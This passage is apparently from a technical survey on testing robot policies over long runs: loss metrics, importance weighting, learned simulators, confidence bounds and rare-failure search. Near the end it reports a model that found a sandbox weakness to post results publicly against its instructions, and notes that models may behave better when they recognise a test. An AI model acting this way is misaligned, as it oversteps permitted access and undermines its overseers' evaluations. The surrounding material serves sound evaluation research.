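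Even a network with no such obvious error can be unreliable over a long run. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023), agents learned by imitation alone to control a simulated walker for 1,000 steps, using continuous actions. To make the problem as easy as possible, the team used 1,000 expert runs, an expert that always took the same action in a given state, and a network able to represent that expert. As training continued, the loss on held-out data fell smoothly, but the total reward swung sharply, sometimes from one update to the next. Block and colleagues traced the swings to the random choice of training examples for each update, which barely changes the predicted actions. The walker's movements then amplify these small differences. Averaging the network's parameters over many updates removed most of the swings.

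Two policies with equal loss can end up far apart. Suppose each policy moves the robot's gripper 0.1 mm too far to the left at every step. Policy A also corrects 1% of any displacement at each step, while policy B adds 1% to it. If the gripper is exactly on the operator's path in every recording, the two policies have the same loss. Running on their own, they drift about 4 mm and 6 mm after 50 steps, a difference that a short trial might not reveal. After 500 steps, policy A is 1 cm off the path and policy B is 1.4 metres off it.

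Real recordings deviate slightly from the path, so the loss would reflect a little of the difference between the two policies. But when the gripper is 1 mm off the path, their actions differ by only 0.02 mm. Block and colleagues prove a general version of this for continuous actions. In some smooth systems, the imitation gap can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the policy is very close to the expert and has a tiny squared-error loss.

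### Recent tests on cars

Later studies tested held-out error in harder driving conditions. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared 82 variants of an imitation-trained driving network on simulated routes averaging 1.5 km. One of the better measures from Codevilla's 2018 study depends only on whether a network steers left, right or straight on. Its correlation with success was 0.65 in that study, but its correlation with the overall driving score was only 0.22 in the new one.

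Aich and colleagues did better with a measure that gives more weight to errors made when the network is uncertain, reaching a correlation of 0.69. They estimated uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network and seeing how much its prediction changed. They also tuned how the measure combines different kinds of error, so its advantage might be smaller on new networks. On longer routes with a real radio-controlled car, ordinary action error tracked the driving score better than this measure did.

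*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for different driving systems, not all of which learned by imitation alone. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between a system's distance from the recorded path and its closed-loop driving score, although the seven pairs of values it lists give about −0.14. A reliable error measure would give a correlation close to −1. The system with the smallest path error had the second-lowest driving score. One reason is that distance from the recorded path can penalise a good alternative, as the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out.

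The NAVSIM benchmark instead checks whether a planned four-second path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. Across eight systems, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving scores. The progress measure alone had a correlation of 0.83, and the collision measure alone 0.45. A very cautious system ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving, which deducts points for going too slowly. Eight systems are a small sample. Aich and colleagues also found a NAVSIM-style score less informative than their own measure, and a four-second plan is too short to show a drift that takes a minute to develop.

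Open-loop loss may track closed-loop failures more reliably among similar networks. Wang and colleagues cite work from Waymo in which the two followed a regular curve as one family of networks was trained with more data and computing power. The pattern did not hold when the comparison included different network designs.

### A robot arm that never moves

Real robot arms show a similar difference between comparing policies of the same design and comparing policies of different designs. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tests four types of policy trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations to put a green ball in a basket using continuous joint commands. Cowling scored 82 trained networks on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 real runs of up to 30 seconds each.

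Within each type, networks with lower error tended to succeed more often, with rank correlations from −0.23 to −0.88. But the number of demonstrations predicted success just as well, and among networks trained on the same demonstrations, error showed no clear relation to success. Across types, the ranking was almost backwards. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. (Most of these comparisons between types are imperfect, because Cowling measured error over between 24 and 100 future steps, depending on the policy.)

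In 96% of its runs, that policy failed because the arm never left its rest position. Most demonstrations began with idle frames, recorded before the operator moved, where the correct prediction was to hold still. A policy that always holds still scores well on those frames, and no recording shows the arm still waiting when it should have started. Cutting the idle frames from the training data raised success from 2 runs in 40 to 34 in 70, even though the error looked slightly worse. Dim lighting during the tests also contributed to the failures.

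Held-out error predicted success much better once the arm had started moving. Two of the policy types had almost equal errors over the same 50 steps, yet one succeeded in 38% of runs and the other in 73%. Among runs in which the arm started moving, they succeeded in 71% and 73%. This failure to move occurs at the start of a run, but the table-clearing robot could freeze in the same way at step 600 if the operator often paused there.

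An engineer also has to check what the loss measures. Some policies learn by repairing deliberately corrupted actions, and their loss measures the error in those repairs instead of the error in the action the robot finally takes. In Cowling's experiments, this loss on held-out data rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the final actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Scoring the final actions is therefore better, with separate scores for the critical parts of a task. Cowling cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which scoring this way made the error track real success more closely. For the table-clearing robot, shutting the dishwasher door should have its own score.

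### Reweighting another policy's runs

If the engineer has logs from an earlier version of the robot that chose its actions with some randomness, *off-policy evaluation* can use them to estimate the total reward a new policy would earn.

The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the probability that the policy chooses the action and the probability that the kitchen responds as it did. The starting state and the kitchen's responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel when we divide one run probability by the other. This leaves a weight for the run:

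w = [new(a₁|s₁) / old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [new(a_H|s_H) / old(a_H|s_H)],

where new(a|s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s. Multiplying a run's old probability by w gives its new probability. The average of w × total reward over the logs is therefore an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected reward, as long as the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take.

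The average of w is 1, but its variance can be very large. Suppose that in every state the squared ratio for a single step averages 1.02, which is roughly the case if the old policy chose evenly between two actions and the new one chooses the first 57% of the time. These averages multiply from step to step, so the average of w² over H steps is 1.02^H. The variance of w is this number minus 1, which is about 6 at 100 steps and about 400 million at 1,000 steps.

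With 100 logged runs, the standard error of the average weight is about 0.25 for a 100-step task. For a 1,000-step task it is about 2,000, although the true average is still 1. The engineer would need about 6 billion runs to reduce the standard error to 0.25.

The logs themselves may not reveal this problem. In the example, a typical 1,000-step run has a weight of about 0.00005, and extremely rare runs with huge weights bring the average up to 1. A hundred logged runs would probably contain none of these, so the estimated reward would be close to zero with little apparent spread. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove that this is the general pattern under fairly mild conditions. A typical run's weight shrinks exponentially with the horizon while the variance of the estimate grows exponentially.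 Their results cover discrete and continuous actions and do not depend on how the agent learned. (In a simulator, an engineer can choose the old policy to make rare failures more common, which gives these weights a more practical use.)

Recordings of the operator are even less suitable if the operator always takes the same action in a given state. If the robot has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing something else at each step, the average weight is only 0.905, the probability that the robot copies the operator for all 1,000 steps. In the other 9.5% of runs, the robot does something the operator never would, and the recordings contain no information about how those runs end.

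### Weights for single steps and states

A reward at step 100 cannot depend on an action at step 101, so *per-decision* weights multiply each reward only by the ratios up to that step. In the example, the average square of the weight is about 7 for the reward at step 100, but 400 million at step 1,000. The method therefore helps least with late failures, and doesn't help if the robot's only reward is a single point at the end.

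Liu and colleagues show that per-decision weights can limit the growth of the variance to H² if later rewards count for less. This holds if the discount factor times the largest possible ratio at one step is at most 1. The largest ratio in the example is 1.14, so each step's reward could count for at most about 88% as much as the one before. A failure 50 steps away would then hardly affect the estimate.

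*State-based* weights avoid the long product. They compare how often the two policies are in a given state and take a given action at step t, regardless of how they got there. If the robot's choices between the two actions have no lasting effect, both policies are equally likely to be in any given state at step 1,000. The weight is then just the ratio for the current action, and the average squared weight is 1.02 instead of 400 million.

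For state-based weights, Liu and colleagues prove that the variance grows at most as H² if the ratios for both states and actions stay below fixed limits and the state probabilities vary smoothly. The total reward can also grow with H, so the relative error need not increase with the horizon. This result assumes that the engineer knows the state ratios exactly, but in practice the engineer has to estimate them from data, which adds error.

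The table-clearing robot may not meet these conditions. The arrangement of dishes in the rack preserves the effects of many earlier choices, including the kind that cause late failures, such as a pan handle left sticking out. Almost the whole history of the run may therefore be recoverable from the state at step 1,000, in which case the state-based weight could vary nearly as much as the full product.

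Neither per-decision nor state-based weights are guaranteed to reduce the variance over short runs. Liu and colleagues give a two-step problem in which the variance is 0.23 with plain weights, 0.27 with per-decision weights and 0.32 with state-based weights. The variance can rise because changing the weights also changes how errors at different steps combine, and these errors can reinforce one another. Per-decision weights cannot increase the variance if runs with larger weights also tend to have larger weighted rewards, which is likely when the new policy favours successful runs.

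### Running the policy in a learned simulator

A *world model* is a network that learns from recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will show after an action. The policy chooses an action based on the predicted images, the world model predicts the next images, and the process repeats. This makes the test closed-loop, unlike a test on held-out recordings.

The simulator's errors also compound, because it predicts each step from its own earlier predictions. Suppose it has a 1-in-1,000 chance per step of an error that changes the outcome, such as making a cup vanish. About 10% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs would contain such an error. If the real robot fails in 9.5% of full runs, the simulator's errors could easily hide the true rate.

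Recent world models can nevertheless rank policies well. In *ProWorld* (2026), simulated success rates for 12 combinations of policy and task had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models. The tasks often took more than half a minute. The developers ran this comparison themselves. Training the simulator on failed runs as well as successful ones reduced its overestimates for weak policies but did not eliminate them. According to the fitted line, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would score about 19%.

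A simulator trained on few failures may not simulate them correctly. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that other world models showed tasks being completed after the robot had failed to grasp the object. Its own training method cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than real robots. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested made the tasks easier than they were, although each comparison used only 5 real runs. The policies in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also scored slightly higher in simulation, even though the starting positions came from the simulator's training range.

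Other kinds of simulator can err in either direction. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) found success rates 9 to 31 points higher in simulation than on the real arm. When paired runs had different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. *GSWorld* (2025), which renders 3D reconstructions of scenes, underestimated success. One policy averaged 41% in simulation and 50% in reality. An engineer therefore can't correct a simulated success rate by subtracting a standard amount.

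High agreement can also come from an easier test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six policies and 540 evaluations. But its world model received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, so the policy did not react to the simulated images. This tests whether the simulator can predict the result of known actions, but not whether the policy and the simulator would stay accurate together over a long run.

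Most of the evidence on run length concerns the simulated images rather than whether simulated success rates match real ones. *PAN* (2025) reports that the consistency score of a world model called Cosmos-2 fell from 93.0 in the first round of simulation, the highest of the models compared, to 63.9 by the end. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), one type of model began to deviate substantially at step 50 in several runs, especially on longer tasks. *WorldProbe* (2026) tested ten public video models and found that the recent ones maintained higher quality over long interactions. *WALL-SS* (2026) extends its tests to 60 seconds, but with a fixed sequence of actions.

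Longer simulations also take more computation, and reducing that computation can make them less reliable. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), reducing the number of sampling steps from 10 to 2 lowered one model's correlation with real success from 0.61 to 0.20. The correlation fell only slightly for two other models, and the test used only one training run of each model.

An engineer could check how far to trust a simulator by comparing the shares of simulated and real runs that have failed by steps 100, 300 and 1,000. The engineer could also start the simulator from a real state recorded at step 900 and simulate only the last 100 steps. This would test how the robot shuts the dishwasher door without 900 steps of simulator error, but it would miss the protruding pan handle unless one of the recorded runs contained it.

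### States missing from the data

The operator never dropped a plate, so the error on held-out recordings applies to the states after a drop only if the robot predicts the operator's actions equally well there. Reweighting requires logged runs in which a plate fell and the old policy then took the actions the new policy would take. A learned simulator can continue from a dropped plate even if its data contain no such accident, but it must then correctly predict the behavior of the plate, the robot and the rest of the kitchen.

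## What a set of full-length runs can establish

Full runs show how the robot handles states that its own actions lead to, such as a kitchen with a broken plate on the floor. But full runs are slow, and some failures happen only once in 10,000 runs.

### After a clean set of runs

Suppose the robot fails in a share p of full runs, and no run affects another. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. After n clean runs, the engineer can reject any value of p that would have made such a result less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

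p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, the bound is 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the bound after 300 clean runs is 1.5%.

The 95% means that if the robot's true failure rate is above 1%, fewer than 5% of such test sets will contain no failures. It is not the probability that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on what the engineer had reason to believe before the test.

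A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs has only a 3% chance of appearing in 300 runs. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the engineer needs about 30,000 runs. At five steps a second, those would take 69 days of continuous running, not counting the time to put the dishes back between runs. Such a failure can still matter, because if 10,000 households each use the robot once a day, one of them will have the failure each day on average. Even 300 clean runs cannot exclude a rate about 100 times higher than this.

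### When some runs fail

If k of the n runs fail, the engineer looks for the largest p that would still give k or fewer failures at least 5% of the time. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and with k = 0 it reduces to the formula above. For 300 runs it gives:

| Failures in 300 runs | Observed rate | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
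| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) use a tighter version of the Clopper–Pearson bound in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* Because the number of successes is always a whole number, the confidence of the standard bound is usually higher than the stated 95%. Their method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count, which makes the confidence exactly 95%. They tested a cloned policy that outputs continuous actions to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 38 of 50 runs in one setting, so its true success rate there is at least 64% with 95% confidence.

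In 1 out of 20 test sets with no failures, the random number exceeds 0.95 and the method gives an upper bound of zero on the failure rate. The method is still valid over many repetitions of the test, but a bound of zero from one test set does not justify releasing a robot. The ordinary bound is safer for rare failures.

Vincent and colleagues also bound the whole distribution of rewards at once. This suits the per-step reward, whose total shows roughly how far the robot got before it jammed. With 300 runs, a standard inequality puts the true share of runs below any given score at most about 7 percentage points above the observed share. Their version is slightly tighter. A bound that covers every score is looser than a bound for one score chosen before testing. If no run scored below 500, the true share below 500 could still be as high as 7% under the standard inequality, but only 1% under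 a bound for that score alone.

### Fifty short runs or five long ones

In 5,000 test steps, the engineer could make 50 runs of 100 steps or 5 runs of 1,000. The better choice depends on the hazard. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Hazard per step | 50 runs of 100 steps | 5 runs of 1,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.0001 at every step | 39% | 39% |
| Zero for 500 steps, then 0.0002 | 0% | 39% |
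| 0.001 for 100 steps, then zero | 99% | 39% |
| 0.001 at every step, but only in one kitchen in ten | 38% | 28% |

If the hazard is constant, only the total number of steps matters. If the hazard begins after step 500, short runs never reach it. Short runs work better when failures come early. They also work better when kitchens differ, if each run uses a different kitchen, because 50 runs will almost certainly include a bad kitchen, while 5 probably won't.

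If all the runs succeed, five long runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% for the full task, and fifty short runs are consistent with a rate of up to 5.8% for the first 100 steps. Without a further assumption, the short runs do not limit the failure rate after step 100. If the engineer assumes a constant hazard, they also give an upper limit of 45% for the full task.

This favours a mix of short and full-length runs. Short runs can cover many kitchens in relatively few steps, but some runs must be full-length because the robot in the second row of the table looks exactly like a perfect one until step 500.

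### Runs that stop before the end

Some runs end before the agent fails or finishes the task, for example because a battery runs down or the laboratory closes. A survival curve still uses the steps observed in these runs. At each step where a failure occurs, the engineer estimates the hazard by dividing the number of failures at that step by the number of runs that reached it. Putting these hazards into the formula for S(t) gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival.

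Suppose 100 runs start and 2 fail at step 200. At step 500 the engineer needs the kitchen back and stops 48 of the 98 survivors, chosen at random. Of the remaining 50, 5 fail at step 800 and the rest finish. The estimated survival is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882, so about 12% of full runs fail. Dividing the 7 failures by all 100 runs gives 7%, which is too low because it treats the 48 stopped runs as successes. Leaving those runs out gives 7 in 52, or 13.5%, which is too high because it ignores the 500 steps they survived.

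The same records give an estimate of the hazard. In the first half of the task, the robots failed 2 times in 49,400 steps, or about once every 25,000 steps. In the second half, they failed 5 times in 24,000 steps, or once every 4,800. With only seven failures, the evidence that the hazard rises is modest. If the hazard were constant, five or more of the seven would still fall in the second half about 4% of the time.

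The reason for stopping a run must be unrelated to how the run is going. If the operator halts a run because a plate is slipping from the gripper, treating it in the curve as an ordinary run that happened to end early makes the estimated failure rate too low. The engineer should count such a run as a failure.

The end of the curve also needs care because it is often based on few runs. If only ten runs reach step 900 and all ten finish, the curve is flat over the last 100 steps, when the robot shuts the dishwasher door. The true chance of failing in those steps could still be 26%.

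### Counting runs that depart from the expert

An audit of the robot's actions can find a mistake, such as leaving the pan handle protruding, before it causes a visible failure, as long as the operator would have placed the pan differently. The operator labels every state the robot reached with the action they would have taken, as in DAgger, and the engineer counts the runs in which any of the robot's actions differs from the operator's label.

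Foster and colleagues prove that the imitation gap is at most R × ρ, where ρ is the true share of runs that contain a disagreement. The bound holds because a run without a disagreement could have come from the operator, and any other run can lose at most R. If none of 300 audited runs contains a disagreement, ρ is at most 1% with 95% confidence. The gap is then at most 0.01 if the robot earns a single point for finishing, or 10 points out of 1,000 under the per-step reward.

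Foster and colleagues also prove that ρ is the same whichever policy acts. An engineer can therefore estimate it from held-out recordings without running the robot, by drawing an action from the robot's policy in every recorded state and counting the recordings with at least one mismatch. The hundred recordings of the table-clearing job should contain about ten mismatches. If these fall in ten different recordings, ρ is at most 16% with 95% confidence.

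This is compatible with the failures of held-out error in driving and robotics, because those studies mostly averaged small errors in continuous actions, whereas ρ counts whole runs with any departure. However, R × ρ assumes the worst outcome after every departure. With μ = 1 and one disagreement per ten of the robot's own runs, it gives about 100 points, while the recoverability bound gives 0.1. Labels on the robot's own runs can narrow this range, because they continue after the first mistake and show whether the robot recovers.

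The audit is also very sensitive to the operator's slips. An operator who mislabels 1 state in 1,000 will produce a false disagreement in 63% of full runs. Asking the operator again about each disputed state would remove most of these false disagreements with little extra work.

Variation in the operator's behavior causes a more basic problem. If the operator goes around the table to the left or right with equal probability, a perfect copy will disagree with the operator in at least half the runs. With continuous actions, ρ is nearly always close to 1.

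### Runs that no test can tell apart

Suppose an auditor receives n complete runs, all made by the operator or all by the robot, and has to say which. To bring the error of the best test below 1 in 10, the auditor needs on the order of 1/D² runs, where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions of runs. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) describes this dependence on D² as a known result, and *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states it as a formula.

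The same fact works in reverse. If even the best test cannot tell the runs apart after n samples, D² must be at most on the order of 1/n. For an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, Foster and colleagues prove that the imitation gap is at most 4R × D². Together these give

imitation gap ≤ constant × R/n.

This result is derived from two published results and is not a theorem in any of these papers, so it is worth checking with actual numbers. If the operator and the robot are equally likely beforehand to have produced the runs, the best test errs with probability at most ½ × e^(−nD²/2). If it errs at least 10% of the time, D² is at most 3.2/n and the gap is at most about 13R/n.

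A simpler argument gives a better constant. Consider a test that labels the runs "robot" if any action differs from the operator's. It never mislabels the operator, and it misses the robot with probability (1 − ρ)^n. If this test also errs at least 10% of the time, then (1 − ρ)^n is at least 0.2 and ρ is at most 1.6/n. For 300 runs, the gap is at most about 5 points out of 1,000. This is the rule of three with a looser error allowance. The horizon affects the bound only through R.

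A very large R makes the bound useless. Suppose the robot could start a fire, and the engineer counts a fire as a loss of a million points. After 300 runs that no test can distinguish from the operator's, the bound on the gap is still more than 5,000 points, five times the most the robot can earn by clearing the table. The engineer would need 1.6 million runs to bring the bound down to one point.

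Comparing the robot's full-length runs with the operator's partly covers harms that nobody observes during the test. If the robot takes the same actions as the operator in the same states, it also causes the same hidden damage at the same rate. But the log must be complete. If it contains joint positions but not grip force, the robot could crack every glass slightly while its runs look identical to the operator's. R also has to include damage that appears later, such as a leak under the dishwasher.

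The most serious objection in practice is that the auditor's test may be weak. The theorem concerns the best possible test, and *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* (Suresh, 2020) describes the standard problem as a choice between two known distributions. An auditor who watches 300 videos knows neither distribution. They may see no difference because they looked at the wrong thing, so seeing none does not bound the gap. Suresh's test tolerates small errors in the assumed distributions, but the auditor still needs a good approximation of each. Labels from the operator are a better basis because, if the expert is consistent, they reveal any recorded action that departs from the expert's.

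Foster and colleagues' bound is weaker for an expert that chooses at random, and the gap can be on the order of R/√n. Cutting that bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs instead of 10.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Engineers usually see results one run at a time, so they may be tempted to stop when the results look good. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of runs and an engineer keeps testing until 300 in a row succeed. Any particular block of 300 runs has only a 5% chance of containing no failures, but such a streak will eventually occur if testing continues, so it would be wrong to report it as if those were the only runs.

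The same problem arises when an engineer compares a new policy with an old one and repeats an ordinary significance test after every trial. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) show in simulation that this pushes the rate of false claims above the chosen limit. Their method, STEP, lets the engineer test after every trial and stay within the limit. The engineer sets a maximum number of trials for each policy, say 500, and an acceptable chance of a false claim, say 5%, which STEP spreads evenly over the trials. Before testing begins, a program calculates which pairs of success counts would justify stopping at each trial. It includes as many pairs as it can while keeping the accumulated chance of a false claim within the allowance up to that trial, whatever success rate the two policies might share.

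In a towel-folding task on a real two-armed robot, a policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials early in training and 92% after more training. The sequential method STEP would have stopped testing after 19 to 23 trials of each version. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, up to 32% fewer than the 554 and 578 needed by two earlier sequential methods.

Small differences between policies take many runs to detect. Two comparisons with 100 trials per policy ended without a decision, although the observed success rates were 59% against 68% and 68% against 76%. Snyder and colleagues calculate that confident decisions would need a limit of about 500 trials if those were the true rates. Comparing rates of rare late failures takes even more runs. An ordinary test needs about 1,800 runs of each policy for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate.

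Partial credit can reduce the number of trials. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduce N-SCORE, which works with any score between 0 and 1. It behaves like a bet that the new policy is better. The stake starts at 1, and each pair of trials multiplies it by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score),

where ξ, the size of the bet, lies between 0 and 1 and has to be set before the trial. If the new policy is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality puts the chance of it ever reaching 20 at no more than 1 in 20. The engineer can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the new policy always scored 0.8, the old one 0.4 and ξ were 0.5, this would take 17 pairs. With pass-or-fail scoring, two policies that never finish the task would both score 0 and the stake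 would never move.

On five long simulated tasks with a budget of 2,000 runs, N-SCORE with partial credit needed 598 runs, while STEP with pass-or-fail scores needed 1,280. On five real-robot tasks with a budget of 500 runs, N-SCORE needed 286 and STEP needed 376. Most of this saving comes from the scoring, since an older betting method given the same partial credit needed 604 runs in simulation and 260 on the real robots.

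When failures come late, partial credit can also rank the wrong policy higher. Suppose the job has eight equal parts, and one robot always completes seven but never shuts the door, so it scores 0.875. Another robot finishes the job in 80% of runs and does nothing in the rest, so it scores 0.8. With enough runs, N-SCORE would rank the robot that never finishes above the one that usually does. An engineer who cares about the door should score that step separately.

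### Whether test runs resemble use

These statistical methods work for discrete or continuous actions and for any kind of training, but their results apply only to the conditions that produced the runs. The 50 towel-folding trials of each policy used five starting positions, ten times each, so they are good evidence about those positions but weaker evidence about others. Similarly, if each kitchen either suits the robot or doesn't, 300 clean runs, with 30 in each of ten kitchens, could be worth little more than ten runs. The upper bound on the share of unsuitable kitchens would then be 26%.

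Changes that look trivial can affect how often a robot succeeds. Vincent and colleagues changed the colours in five simulated tasks after training. Turning a can lime green and the floor beige greatly reduced success, while turning a cube blue in another task had little effect. The ice-pouring robot succeeded in 38 of 50 runs when no other object on the table was red, but in only 4 of 50 when a second red object was in view.

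More testing under the old conditions does not help with this. If 5% of real kitchens are of a kind the test never included, 300 clean runs bound the overall failure rate at about 6%, because the agent could fail in 1% of the familiar kitchens and all of the others. A million clean runs would only lower that bound to about 5%.

The runs can also differ from real use in length. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. Limited internal use revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in few steps. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. Earlier models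 had given up on that part, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then made the submission. A test that stopped after half an hour would have missed the submission.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, which is a plausible reason for a hazard that rises with time. Such models have almost certainly been trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, but testing them for too short a time causes the same problem.

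OpenAI paused access, trained the model to keep its instructions in mind, and built new evaluations from the incidents. It now argues that evaluations should match real use in the kinds of task and the length of runs. It also replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity.

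OpenAI chose trajectories to replay because they had gone wrong before, so the replays are useful evidence about known failures but don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. They are also imperfect copies, and OpenAI notes that the model may not repeat the same action. If the model misbehaves in half of all replays of a situation, one clean replay shows very little. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but doesn't give the number of sessions. If there were 1,000, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 0.3%, by the rule of three.

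Some language models can also recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, test runs and real runs come from different distributions however closely the tasks match, and more test runs only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves under test. Making tests harder to distinguish from real work reduces the problem, but the engineer then needs evidence that the model cannot distinguish them.

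Runs from limited real use avoid much of this mismatch. The first 300 tables that the robot clears in customers' homes, with someone watching, support the same 1% bound as 300 test runs, but under conditions closer to those that matter. The bound still covers only households like the first ones, and the robot may break customers' plates during these runs.

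## Searching for rare late failures

A robot that fails in one full run in a million will almost certainly pass a test of 300 runs. Estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 million ordinary runs, because the number needed is (1 − p)/(p × e²) for a failure rate p and a relative standard error e. At five steps a second, that many runs of the table-clearing job would take about 630 years.

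*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures occur. One example of a jammed door may be enough to start repairing the robot, but deciding whether to release it requires the failure rate. Most methods for these goals need a simulator, so their results depend on how accurately it models the physics.

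### Making failures likelier

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change:

1. List the random events that the simulator controls, such as a slipping plate or a knock to the arm, with their normal probabilities.
2. Raise the probabilities of events that tend to cause failures.
3. Run the unchanged robot many times in the altered simulator.
4. Give each failed run a weight, equal to the normal probability of its random events divided by their altered probability.
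5. Add up the weights of the failed runs and divide by the number of all runs.

Suppose the dishwasher door jams only if the arm takes a hard knock at step 980, which happens in one run in a million. If the simulator produces the knock in half the runs, each failure has a weight of 2 in a million. In 100 runs about 50 fail, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.000002/100, or 1 in a million. The standard error is 10% of the estimate, and getting the same precision from ordinary runs would take 100 million of them.

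The estimate is correct on average if the altered simulator can produce every failure that the normal one can. Its precision also depends on how similar the weights are. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write the squared relative error after N runs as

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is the share of altered runs that fail and D measures how unequal the weights of those failures are. In the example, r is one half and D is zero.

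Long runs are difficult because D can become huge, for the same reason that weights on logged runs do. Suppose the engineer also alters a random event at each of the 1,000 steps, and none of these events affects the door. If each alteration is as small as the difference between the two policies in the example with logs, D is about 400 million. Getting the error down to 10% then takes about 80 billion runs, 800 times as many as with ordinary sampling.

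The altered simulator should therefore change the probabilities of events only in the states where they matter. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to choose the altered probabilities for each state. Its probabilities start close to the normal ones. After each batch of runs, the program takes the fixed share that came closest to failure and temporarily counts them as failures. It then adjusts the network to make the events in those runs more likely, taking the runs' weights into account. As later batches come closer to failure, the program tightens its definition until only real failures count.

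This method was tested on a simulated pendulum that a hand-written controller tried to balance for 20 steps against random torques. The test therefore evaluates the sampling method, not an imitation-learned agent. With continuous torques, the pendulum fell in about 2 runs in 100,000. Ordinary sampling with 50,000 runs estimated this rate with an average relative error of 103% over ten repetitions. The learned method's average error was 51% with one network and 10% with two. With discrete torques, the best version of the learned method used four networks and had an average error of 11%, compared with 99% for ordinary sampling.

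The single network did badly with continuous torques because the pendulum can fall to the left or the right, and the network tended to learn only one side. Its estimates were about half the true failure rate. They also agreed closely with one another, so repeating the analysis would not have revealed the error. The method also failed in early trials with high-dimensional disturbances. Results from a 20-step task are also weak evidence about how the method would perform on a 1,000-step one.

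For language models, Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model that is more likely to produce the failure, sample text from it, and weight each text by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Because the failure is too rare to learn from directly, they train the copy on a substitute signal. If the failure is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command. The signal can include harmless cases, but it must not leave out a common route to the failure. A penalty discourages the copy from moving too far from the original.

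Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, whose actions are discrete tokens. GPT-2 learned by imitation alone. For one family of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. On GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repetitions. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but far less precise than a 10% error. The observed weights still can't be used to detect a route to failure that the copy never takes.

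### Copying runs that move towards failure

Multilevel splitting keeps every probability at its normal value and spends more simulation time on runs that have already moved towards failure. It needs a *progress measure*, a number that rises as failure approaches, and a series of levels on that measure:

1. Start n runs and continue each one until it reaches the first level or ends.
2. Record the share that reached the level, and save the complete state of each of these runs at that moment.
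3. Start n new runs from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh random events.
4. Repeat for each further level. The last level is the failure itself.
5. Multiply the recorded shares together.

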